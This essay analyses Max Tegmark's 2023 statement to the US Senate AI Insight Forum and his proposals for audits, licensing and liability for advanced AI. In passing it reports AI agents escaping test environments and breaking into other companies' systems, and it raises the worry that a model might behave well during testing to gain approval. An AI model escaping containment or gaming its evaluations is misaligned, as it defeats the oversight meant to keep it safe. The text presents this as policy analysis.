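# Max Tegmark's 2023 statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum

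## What was the statement, and what happened at the forum?

On 24 October 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark gave the United States Senate a written statement on artificial intelligence for its second AI Insight Forum. The forums were nine closed-door meetings between senators and outside experts, and the theme of the second was innovation. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) argued that people can have the benefits of AI without building systems they cannot control, and that regulation would protect innovation. He ended with five requests to Congress; the main ones were independent audits and government licences for the most capable systems.

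Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where much of his research is in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internals of AI systems to work out how and why they behave as they do. He came to the Senate as president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit he co-founded that has campaigned since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. FLI makes grants, does policy research and lobbies governments. In 2017 it coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for governing AI.

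### The pause letter

By October 2023 Tegmark was best known for *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had published in March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model and the state of the art. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree to the pause. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance.

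Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories to the letter on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Tegmark put the number at more than 30,000 by October. FLI admitted that the letter had spread on social media earlier than planned and that pranksters, or people with worse motives, had added some names to the early list without consent.

In his statement Tegmark complained that many headlines had missed a qualification in the open letter. Its signatories did not want "a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models. They had also asked researchers to work on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to understand. Tegmark quoted the passage correctly, and his colleagues at the Future of Life Institute had made the same point within days of the letter's release. *FAQs about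 FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request covered neither AI research as a whole nor products already on the market, and that it concerned "a very small pool of actors". Still, the headlines had the central request right. The signatories did want the leading laboratories to stop what they were doing for six months, and they also raised the much broader question of whether society should "automate away all the jobs".

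The letter also listed longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. Each of Tegmark's five recommendations to Congress had appeared in some earlier form on that list. He described the six-month pause to the senators but did not ask them for it.

### Some terms

"More powerful than GPT-4" is hard to define without knowing roughly how a model is made. A model is an enormous collection of numbers, called model weights. Developers start with numbers that do nothing useful and then run a long computation, called a training run, on many specialised chips. This repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model's output fits the examples in its training data. FLI suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for the power of the resulting model,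 so that a pause could apply to all runs above some threshold.

Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Tegmark called publishing the weights "an irreversible act" because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Three more terms describe what a system can do. General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, can handle a wide range of tasks, including some that its designers did not plan for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary, and FLI's own FAQ set the bar rather high, at systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Superintelligence means AI that is far beyond humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the statement, Tegmark calls superintelligence "uncontrollable AI". He does not use the term AGI there, although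 he used it with a reporter the same day, so his wording in interviews does not always match his text.

### Why the doors were closed

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, announced the forums in a June 2023 speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. In a normal hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each senator then asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated matters. Schumer said that such hearings would not produce the right policies, and that AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. He wanted developers, critics, unions and civil rights leaders to debate the problems around one table, "doing years of work in a matter of months".

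The forums replaced hearings as the setting for this conversation, but hearings kept their legal and legislative role. Schumer said in the same speech that the forums "can't and won't replace" the work of the Senate's committees, which went on holding hearings and were still supposed to write the bills.

Schumer hosted the series with Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, both Republicans. Axios (2023) reported that these four would guide the questioning at the first forum, on 13 September, and that other senators could not make remarks or question the speakers. In July, according to VentureBeat, Schumer had said he wanted the experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen".

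Many people disliked the closed format. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had co-written a proposal to license high-risk AI, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and spoke at the seventh forum, defended the format in *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023). He said that with no cameras in the room, nobody was after a partisan television moment, and that the senators who came were well informed and wanted to learn. Capps was an invited guest, not a neutral judge, but his complaint about televised hearings is fair.

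The forum's format left a thin public record. Reporters could not attend, and because of the rules, one participant in the first forum would describe it to Jalonick and O'Brien only anonymously. The record consists of the hosts' remarks, what participants chose to tell the press, and the written statements, which Schumer's office put online in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The statements are the main record because they are complete and in each participant's own words. However, they are much weaker evidence of what anyone said at the meeting than of what participants prepared for it.

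### The second forum

The meeting of 24 October lasted three hours, half as long as the first. More than 60 senators had attended in September, but participants told VentureBeat that about 20 senators and 60 staff members attended at least part of the October meeting. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, lists 21 participants by name, and TIME gives the same number. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* gives 23, but does not include a full list that might account for the other two.

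Three of the 21 were well-known technology investors: Marc Andreessen, John Doerr and Steve Case. Company executives included Patrick Collison of the payments firm Stripe, Manish Bhatia of the chipmaker Micron and Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which builds language models. Half a dozen were academics, including Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. Amanda Ballantyne came from the trade union federation AFL-CIO, Derrick Johnson from the civil rights organisation NAACP, and Alexandra Reeve Givens from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on digital rights. Nobody on the list came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Tegmark accused these companies of racing towards superintelligence, and in his statement he cites their chief executives as having acknowledged a risk of human extinction.

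Schumer had divided the theme into "transformational" innovation, meaning new cures, cleaner energy and scientific discovery, and "sustainable" innovation, meaning the safeguards that keep AI from doing harm. His preview the week before, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Upcoming Second Bipartisan AI Insight*, included among those harms the chance that the technology "becomes unmanageable or worse", so Tegmark's subject was nominally on the agenda.

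Much of the discussion seems to have been about funding and workers. Venkatasubramanian told TIME that when Schumer asked for a show of hands on whether AI innovation would need significant federal funding, every hand went up. Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on technology and national security, told FedScoop (*Sen. Chuck Schumer’s second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding*, 2023) that the three main topics were research funding, the supply of skilled workers (including more visas for foreign ones), and safeguards. Rounds mentioned disagreements over large language models, privacy, and control of training data.

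Participants disagreed most sharply over how much regulation is reasonable. The week before, Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" in which, as Miller put it, he appeared to equate AI regulation with murder. Evan Smith, who runs the supply-chain company Altana, told VentureBeat that the most extreme positions included creating a new federal agency "to regulate and license all things AI", and that he was glad to hear firm objections to it. Smith did not say who held this position. It resembles Tegmark's but is broader, since Tegmark wanted licences only for highly capable general-purpose systems and for narrow ones in high-risk uses.

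Tegmark told FedScoop that the forum had been highly productive, but that he had met "a great unwillingness to discuss large-scale risks", particularly AGI. He said he was the only one who really raised the subject, and that another speaker explicitly said they should not talk about it. He told TIME that another attendee had shut him down when he tried to bring up the "crazy, reckless race toward superintelligence". He said it had felt like being in *Don't Look Up*, a film in which scientists fail to get anyone to take an approaching comet seriously. In the Washington Examiner's milder account, a fellow speaker recommended leaving superintelligence out of the event.

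Three outlets reported the exchange, but all got it from Tegmark. He did not name the other speaker in any of them, and no other participant is on record confirming it. It is also unclear how forceful the exchange was, because advising someone to leave a topic for another day is milder than shutting them down.

Other people's accounts mostly match Tegmark's on the facts but differ on whether there was anything to regret. Participants who spoke to Miller used words like "encouraging", "civil" and "optimistic". VentureBeat had wondered whether Andreessen and Tegmark, who held opposing positions in the debate, would drown out everyone else. Venkatasubramanian said that they had not: "The expected issues came up but didn't dominate". The reporter took this to include existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something close to it. Givens said that "luckily" the conversation had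 been more nuanced. They may well all have been describing the same few minutes, in which Tegmark raised superintelligence and the others moved on. He thought the others had avoided the most important question, while they thought the discussion had stayed on topic.

Schumer gave the official account in a Senate speech the next day, which his office published as *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan*. He said there was "universal agreement" on significant federal investment, and that nearly everyone in the room had treated about $32 billion for non-defence AI as "a floor, not a ceiling". That figure came from a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan advisory body. It is an annual sum to be reached in stages, and Rounds spoke of $8 billion in the first year, $16 billion in the second and $32 billion in the third. A participant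 had already suggested $32 billion at the first forum, as Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*.

After money, Schumer turned to speed and then to China. If China took the lead in AI, he said, it would become the largest economy and set authoritarian values for the technology, and his Republican colleagues worried about national security as well. He came to guardrails last, but was firm that only government could impose them, because companies could not be expected to restrain themselves. The harms he listed were job loss, racial and gender bias, and economic displacement, and he did not mention superintelligence, audits or licences. He did warn that without guardrails the whole enterprise "could go off the rails", which might generously be read as a reference to Tegmark.

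The subject did get its own session, the eighth forum, on 6 December. Schumer had listed "guarding against doomsday scenarios" as a topic in June, which may be why a speaker in October thought it could wait, though nobody has said so. He opened the session by asking seventeen participants for their "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe. Participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the pause letter, but not Tegmark.

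## Why did Tegmark say that innovation does not need uncontrollable AI?

Tegmark said another speaker had advised against discussing superintelligence at the forum, but he devoted most of the first half of his written statement to it. He begins his argument by dividing AI into three categories. He defines narrow systems as those that developers design and optimise for a single task or domain. Controllable general-purpose systems have general ability up to about the level of the brightest human minds, and perhaps beyond it in some domains. Uncontrollable systems are superintelligent, far beyond people at nearly everything.

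The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People could not understand or effectively control a superintelligent system.
2. Such a system could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction.
3. Narrow and controllable general-purpose AI can provide nearly all the benefits that anyone has so far imagined from AI.
4. Superintelligence is not inevitable, and a country that won the race to build it would not be safer.

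Conclusion: the United States can have innovation without superintelligence, and nobody should build superintelligence before people know how to keep it in check.

Premise 3 alone implies that innovation is possible without superintelligence. The claim that nobody should build superintelligence yet is much stronger and needs the other three premises. Tegmark also makes his case a little easier by defining innovation as "new ideas that make life better", which excludes disastrous inventions.

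Tegmark's statement does not use the term AGI, but its category of controllable AI can include systems that match the brightest people alive, which many definitions would count as AGI. He warned about superintelligence and did not oppose all human-level AI.

Tegmark sorts general systems by how capable they are and whether people can control them, but he assumes that the more capable systems are the ones people can't control. His categories therefore leave out a system of merely human ability that people fail to control, and a superintelligence that they do control.

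### Could people control a superintelligence?

Tegmark wrote that superintelligent systems "by definition cannot be understood or effectively controlled by humans", but a definition cannot establish that. If people define superintelligence by its abilities, whether anyone could control it is still a question of fact. Similarly, someone could define a supertall building as one more than a kilometre high, but whether people could evacuate it would depend on the stairs and lifts.

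Tegmark has not kept to his own definition. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he described superintelligence to a radio host only as computers "vastly smarter than us in every way". Even in the Senate statement, he left open approving such systems once there were adequate protocols for controlling them, which would make no sense if they were uncontrollable by definition.

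*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) gives the argument that the definition leaves out. Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and he wrote the statement for the eighth forum, in December. He first argues that when researchers automate a task such as chess, machines usually overtake the best humans quickly and stay ahead. He expects the same for scientific research, persuasion and strategies for gaining power.

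Bourgon then says that training an AI system is closer to growing it than to designing it, and that nobody can interpret the trillions of weights that result. Developers therefore cannot make sure that the system's goals match their own, which is known as the alignment problem. If its goals conflict with ours and it is much more capable than we are, its goals will probably prevail. He compares this with how humans have wiped out many species without any hostility towards them.

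This is a real argument, but its premises could be false. Chess programs show that machines can overtake people at a task, but they have no aims outside the game, so they are poor evidence about a more general system's aims. Bourgon also qualifies his conclusion more carefully than Tegmark. He predicts loss of control if developers build such systems "with anything like our current technical understanding", and he thinks alignment is solvable in principle, though it may take generations.

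Seven weeks before the forum, Tegmark had argued that control was possible. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that powerful software should carry a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules, and that chips should not run any program without one. A machine for synthesising DNA, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. They wrote that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible." Finding the proof might take enormous intelligence, but checking it is mechanical and takes little computation, so nobody has to trust or understand the AI that found it.

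The mathematical part of this proposal looks much better now than it did in 2023. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Humans cannot read it, as TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) noted, but Alpöge posted it in Lean, a formal language that computers can check. The Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People can therefore rely on the work of a system they do not understand, as long as they can check the work.

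Deciding what to prove is harder, because a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" has no exact statement, unlike the Riemann hypothesis. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that requirement but set it aside for easier ones, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Some researchers doubt that the approach can work at all. Roman Yampolskiy, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), thought it would be impossible to prove a system safe even if someone built a safe one. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who pointed out that any such proof would assume current physics and might become irrelevant when physicists next revise it.

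The remaining part of premise 1 is that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. That is a good reason for caution, but it describes the current state of research, which could change.

### Omaar's objection and the three-year remark

Others at the eighth forum thought the whole subject too speculative. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar compared fears of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would make a black hole and destroy the Earth. No black hole appeared, and Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, thinks it would have been a mistake to halt the physics because of such a remote possibility. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2023) called the fears of catastrophe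 "vastly overhyped".

Omaar particularly disliked religious language, which she thought polarising. Tegmark's written statement contains none, but he told the Washington Examiner on the day of the forum that superintelligence amounted to "playing God", so her complaint could also be made against him.

The collider comparison is less convincing. Physicists could answer the black-hole worry with well-tested theory, and with the fact that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. Nobody has comparable theory or evidence for advanced AI. Omaar describes research on AI safety as nascent, and she concedes that policymakers cannot tell which experts are right about AGI. She proposes an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would develop tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and prepare a response. Her objection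 therefore counts against confident predictions of doom much more than against preparation.

Tegmark told the Washington Examiner he was convinced that AI could become smarter than humans within three years. Those three years ended in October 2026 without a superintelligence. This does not strictly refute him, because he said "could", but his own prediction went well beyond the forecasts he and Omohundro had cited in September 2023. Those gave median estimates of 2027 or 2032 for AGI, depending on the definition, with superintelligence a few years later.

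Late-2026 forecasts are closer to the earlier of those dates. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%, according to Digg (2026). Both forecasts are for AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence. Tegmark was probably too early, but perhaps not by much.

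OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These agents fall into one of the gaps in Tegmark's categories, because they were far short of superintelligence but their developers still failed to control them.

### Benefits without superintelligence

Tegmark wrote that, with further refinement, "the current generation of AI systems" could deliver nearly all the benefits people had conceived so far. He attributed this to "experts" but did not name them, and the statement has no footnotes. He added, "We do not need more powerful systems to reap these benefits."

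Tegmark's claim now looks wrong if it is applied to GPT-4 and the other AI of 2023. He listed scientific discovery and healthcare among the benefits, but the models of 2023 could not have come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that gave Microsoft's diagnostic system and generalist physicians the same simulated cases. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study did not involve real patients, and a correct diagnosis is only part of treatment. Still, people had already conceived of better diagnosis as a benefit of AI by 2023, and more capable systems seem to provide more of it.

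Tegmark could fairly reply that none of this needed superintelligence. His controllable category explicitly includes systems that surpass the brightest people in some domains, and a system that can prove great theorems or diagnose rare diseases may still be well below human level at many other tasks. Premise 3 therefore holds up if it is about controllable AI in general, but not if it is about the AI of 2023. The pause letter does little to weaken his position either, because a six-month halt would have delayed these systems without ruling them out.

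However, if this reply counts every useful system as controllable until something goes wrong, no evidence could ever show that people need anything more powerful. The premise also covers only benefits that people had already thought of, whereas much of the hope for superintelligence is for benefits that nobody has thought of yet. Even Bourgon, who wanted an international ban on smarter-than-human AI until it is safe, said that truly intelligent machines with the right goals could create "a radically more prosperous future". Delaying that future might well be wise, but people would go without its benefits in the meantime, which Tegmark barely mentions.

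### The race with China

In May 2023, OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would be difficult to stop because it was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Tegmark quoted this to the senators and disagreed. In his view, companies are racing because of investment and "perverse profit incentives". He added that even if America "won" the race, it would risk its stability, its security and possibly the human species.

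American companies are not the only ones in the race, though, and many people in Washington think this settles the matter. If the United States holds back and China does not, the argument goes, China gets there first. Marc Andreessen, the investor who sat on the same panel as Tegmark, had noticed how well this argument worked. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, reported his remark that mentioning China changes the discussion.

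David Feith of the Hudson Institute made a recent version of this argument in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). He told a Senate committee that America must win, and warned that Beijing could use AI to track and coerce individuals and then export the same tools to other governments. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that China meaningfully lagged only in computing power. Tegmark told the Washington Examiner that he also worried about China using AI to attack Taiwan or the United States, but thought that superintelligence built in America deserved equal concern.

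Much of the argument about China concerns surveillance, weapons and economic strength. None of these requires superintelligence, and Tegmark was not asking the United States to fall behind in them. The value of reaching superintelligence first depends on premise 1. Winning might be worth a great deal if the winner can control the system, but if nobody can, it hardly matters whose system it is. Beall (2025) took the second view in testimony to a House committee. He wanted America to beat China commercially and militarily, but said the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", and he was open to a narrow deal with Beijing if each side could verify it.

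Such talks have some basis. Wasil and Durgin (2024) compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries and found experts on each side who were concerned about the risks of AGI. That concern is still far from an agreement that either government would trust.

The United States may also have some room to be careful. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. He also cites an estimate that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's computing power, so the US lead is less secure than the first figure suggests. Feith wants to use export controls to preserve that lead, while Bourgon wanted to use them to stop countries outside a safety coalition from training dangerous systems.

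### Social media and Three Mile Island

Tegmark gave the senators two historical warnings. The first was social media, where companies built algorithms to recommend whatever kept users engaged. According to Tegmark, the algorithms came to favour anger, polarisation and fabricated news, and damaged mental health and public debate. He presented this as settled and cited no studies, although researchers still disagree about how much of the damage the algorithms caused.

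A recommender is a reasonable example of how a system can pursue a measurable target, such as engagement, with results that its makers did not intend. But it is a narrow system, and the companies could have changed its target or switched it off. They had little commercial reason to do so. The example supports oversight of ordinary AI products better than it supports a special fear of superintelligence.

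The second warning was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room indicator led the operators to think it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling water because they did not realize the reactor was losing coolant, and the core overheated. Tegmark said that sufficient oversight, auditing and training would probably have prevented the accident, and that it led to a "near-complete shuttering" of the American nuclear industry.

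The industry did not shut down. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 69 operable reactors at the end of 1979 and 112 in 1990, and their annual output more than doubled over that period. Tegmark is more accurate about new construction, since the same table shows no construction permits from 1980 until it ends in 2003. But orders had collapsed before the accident. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, and only 13 in the four years from 1975 to 1978. By the end of 1978, they had also cancelled 53 of the 124 reactors they would eventually cancel.

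Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, put most of the blame on causes other than the accident. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to about 3% after the oil shocks, which left utilities with far more capacity than they needed. Interest rates reached around 20%, which made it ruinous to borrow for a reactor that took many years to build, and some builders had started work with as little as a tenth of the design complete. GAO, Congress's audit office, likewise listed the 1973 oil embargo, the recession and earlier safety rules ahead of the accident.

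Tegmark was also wrong about the causes. He said that engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, had found the design fault but failed to notify customers. According to *The Need for Change* (1979), by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the company had noticed that operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling in an earlier incident. Thirteen months before the meltdown, he urged the company in the strongest terms to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. The commissioners thought that the fundamental problems were with people and organisations, and that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor.

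A weaker version of Tegmark's lesson still holds. An accident that physically hurts almost nobody can badly damage an industry, so the industry has an interest in rules that prevent one. The commission found that the radiation from Three Mile Island would have a negligible effect on physical health, yet it put the accident's direct cost at $1 billion to $2 billion. GAO thought the accident had solidified public opposition to nuclear power. Koomey and Hultman, who play down its importance, agree that it damaged the industry's credibility and raised the cost of plants under construction. Better rules were also possible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, says in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the changes made afterwards, including better operator training and at least two resident inspectors at each plant, made reactors significantly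 safer.

But the same regulator was already in charge in 1979. It had granted the reactor an operating licence 13 months before the accident, with several safety issues unresolved. The presidential commission concluded that "regulations alone cannot assure safety". It found that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety, and that its rules had become so extensive that companies mistook compliance for safety.

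## What did the five recommendations ask for, and could they work?

Tegmark asked Congress to enact five measures. Audits came first on his list, and he thought that better oversight and auditing would probably have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. The list is short and has no numerical thresholds, penalties or draft legal text, so anyone judging whether it could work has to supply many of the details.

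### Audits and licences

In the first and by far the longest recommendation, Tegmark called for independent audits and a government licence before deployment for highly capable general-purpose AI, and for narrow AI meant for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. Other narrow AI, such as a chess program, would not need an audit or a licence.

A system "should not be deployed" unless its developer had shown that it was fit for use, and the government would not have to show that it was dangerous. This matters most when little is known about a system, because the lack of evidence would then be a reason not to release it. American law took the opposite approach. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing AI, any American firm could legally train a model of any size and accept any level of risk.

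Auditors would evaluate the developer's safety and security procedures before training, then assess the system's risks, reliability and ethical problems before deployment. The system would pass the second audit only if it posed no "undue risk" and its expected benefits outweighed its harms. Auditors would also consider what might happen if the developer published the model weights, and the licence would restrict publication and access accordingly. Monitoring and reporting would continue for as long as the system existed, much as drug companies must keep reporting side effects.

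In July, Aguirre (2023) had asked for similar licences on FLI's behalf in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*. He also asked for a federal power to pause all work beyond GPT-4, which Tegmark did not request.

### The other four measures

Tegmark's second recommendation was compulsory cybersecurity standards to keep foreign powers from stealing American models and using them against the United States. Anyone who bought or rented a large amount of computing hardware, or began a large training run, would have to register, which would help enforce the standards. Licensing also depends on registration, since auditors can only examine projects they know about. The standards might not prevent every theft. *Certified Safe* cites research from the think tank RAND which found that even heavy spending on security may not keep out an attacker with a state's resources.

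Third, he wanted a central federal authority to monitor, evaluate and regulate general-purpose AI. Existing agencies would mostly keep regulating narrow AI in their own fields, such as finance and healthcare. He did not say who would license narrow systems for critical infrastructure, but presumably it would be the agency for that sector. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that an AI "super-regulator" could end up with unclear or conflicting jurisdiction. Tegmark's split avoids some of this, but a hospital chatbot built on a general-purpose model would still fall under two regulators. The brief did favour outside audits and the reporting of harmful incidents, which are both in his first recommendation.

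The fourth measure was liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from liability for what their users post, and Tegmark wanted Congress to make clear that it does not cover what an AI system generates, even when a user wrote the prompt. Developers of advanced general-purpose systems would be liable for the harm those systems caused, which would give them a financial reason to be careful. He did not say whether victims would have to prove negligence or whether holding a licence would be a defence, though the answer to either question could decide most cases.

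Tegmark's last recommendation was federal funding for safety research, better ways to measure risk, and countermeasures against misuse. He named no sum, but a month earlier he and Omohundro had cited an estimate that the world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety research that year, compared with $63 billion on cosmetic surgery. This was probably his least controversial request, and the licences depend on it, because auditors would need tests that researchers have yet to develop.

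### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to build Heron, a new general-purpose model. It rents many chips and registers both the lease and the training run. It already meets the cybersecurity standards. An independent auditor checks who can access the weights, what tests Larkfield will run during training, and who has the authority to stop it. Training then takes four months.

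The auditor tests the finished model and finds that Heron writes good code and gives sound medical information, but with its filters off it also gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. The filters work well on Larkfield's own servers, but anyone with the weights could remove them. The federal authority therefore grants a licence on condition that Larkfield keeps the weights private and limits which employees can access them.

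Six months after release, hospitals notice that Heron confuses two drugs with similar names. Larkfield has to report the fault and fix it. The authority could presumably suspend the licence if Larkfield refused, though Tegmark does not mention such a power. A patient who took the wrong drug sues Larkfield. The company cannot claim immunity under Section 230 on the grounds that a nurse typed the question, but the patient still has to win under whatever liability standard Congress has chosen.

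Larkfield next plans to build Osprey, an AI system it expects to outperform people at nearly everything. Larkfield cannot explain how its staff would correct or stop the system. If the auditor learns this before training, Osprey counts as uncontrollable AI, so Larkfield gets no licence to develop it and cannot start training.

But suppose Larkfield had expected Osprey to be only somewhat better than Heron, and finds out what it can do from tests at the end of training. If the authority then refuses a licence to deploy it, the refusal protects the public much less than an earlier one would, because the weights already exist, a thief could copy them, and Larkfield's own engineers may already be using the model.

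### What the text leaves open

Tegmark asks for licences "before deployment", but two sentences later he refers to licences for developing uncontrollable AI. He seems to mean that most systems need a licence only for release, while an uncontrollable one needs a licence even for training and will not get it. Few developers would volunteer that their project was uncontrollable, so someone else would have to identify these projects before training starts. Tegmark gives no test for identifying them, and he does not say that a bad result in the pre-training audit would block training.

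*Certified Safe* has a more definite scheme. Any developer planning a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would need a permit to start. The developer would have to predict how well the model would perform at various points in training, and the regulator could halt the run if the results went far beyond the predictions, for example if the model matched the best existing systems only a third of the way through. This might well catch Osprey in time. But the scheme measures only how capable a model is, so the regulator would still need another way to find out whether people could control it.

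Requiring a permit to train AI models might also raise legal problems. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment does not rule out licensing models, but the government would have to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in a model.

It is also unclear whether "deployment" includes a company's use of its own model. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards and wider access, including the ability to change code or launch new training runs. There are no customers to complain if something goes wrong. Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use also "remains an open question", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

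Recent incidents have made this gap look serious. In September 2026, Google said that one of its Gemini models had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied to them. A licence needed only for public release would not prevent accidents during testing. Tegmark's audit before training might help if the auditors examined how the company planned to contain its tests.

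### Drugs and aircraft

Tegmark cited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as evidence that Congress can make risky products safe without losing their benefits. Both agencies require approval before sale, but they reach their decisions differently.

For a new aircraft, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on a list of requirements and a test for each. In the examples *Certified Safe* gives, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet up, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of these. Engineers can write such rules because they understand very well how aircraft fly and fail.

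Drug approval relies more on trial results. The company tests a compound for toxicity, then gives it to thousands of patients in several rounds of trials, and FDA experts take six to ten months to review the results. Evaluating AI is closer to this, since developers find out what a model can do largely by testing it. However, some researchers worry that an AI system might behave well during testing in order to get approved, which a drug cannot do.

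If Congress followed the drug model faithfully, it would also regulate companies' internal use of AI systems. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must send the FDA detailed plans and results before and during testing, long before a drug goes on sale.

The comparison with drugs fails on recalls. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. FDA staff recovered the remaining 234 gallons, and the following year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. Nobody could recover every copy of a published model this way, which is a good argument for Tegmark's proposed limits on releasing weights.

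Neither the FDA nor the FAA waits for absolute certainty. The FDA approves drugs with known side effects, and the FAA had certified the Boeing 737-9 MAX before grounding it in early 2024. But Tegmark would refuse uncontrollable AI until "we can be absolutely certain" that the safeguards are sufficient, a standard no field of engineering meets. Even Ng, who thinks the fear of extinction is hype, put the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity within a century at about one in ten million in an illustrative calculation, so a regulator who accepted his figure would still not be absolutely certain.

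Taken literally, Tegmark's wording amounts to a permanent ban, although "until" suggests that he expected somebody to meet the standard one day. He was less strict in a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023), where he said that AGI should be illegal without "quantitative safety bounds at least" and compared this to knowing what percentage of patients will suffer side effects. A regulator could apply that test once somebody had decided how much risk was acceptable.

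### What would count as proof?

Tegmark told the senators that developers should have to prove their systems suitable, and he hoped for AI that was "provably safe". In the December talk he explained that his research sought proof that the laws of physics would make the harm impossible, not proof "in the weak sense of persuading some judge". He did not specify in his Senate statement which kind of proof a licence would require.

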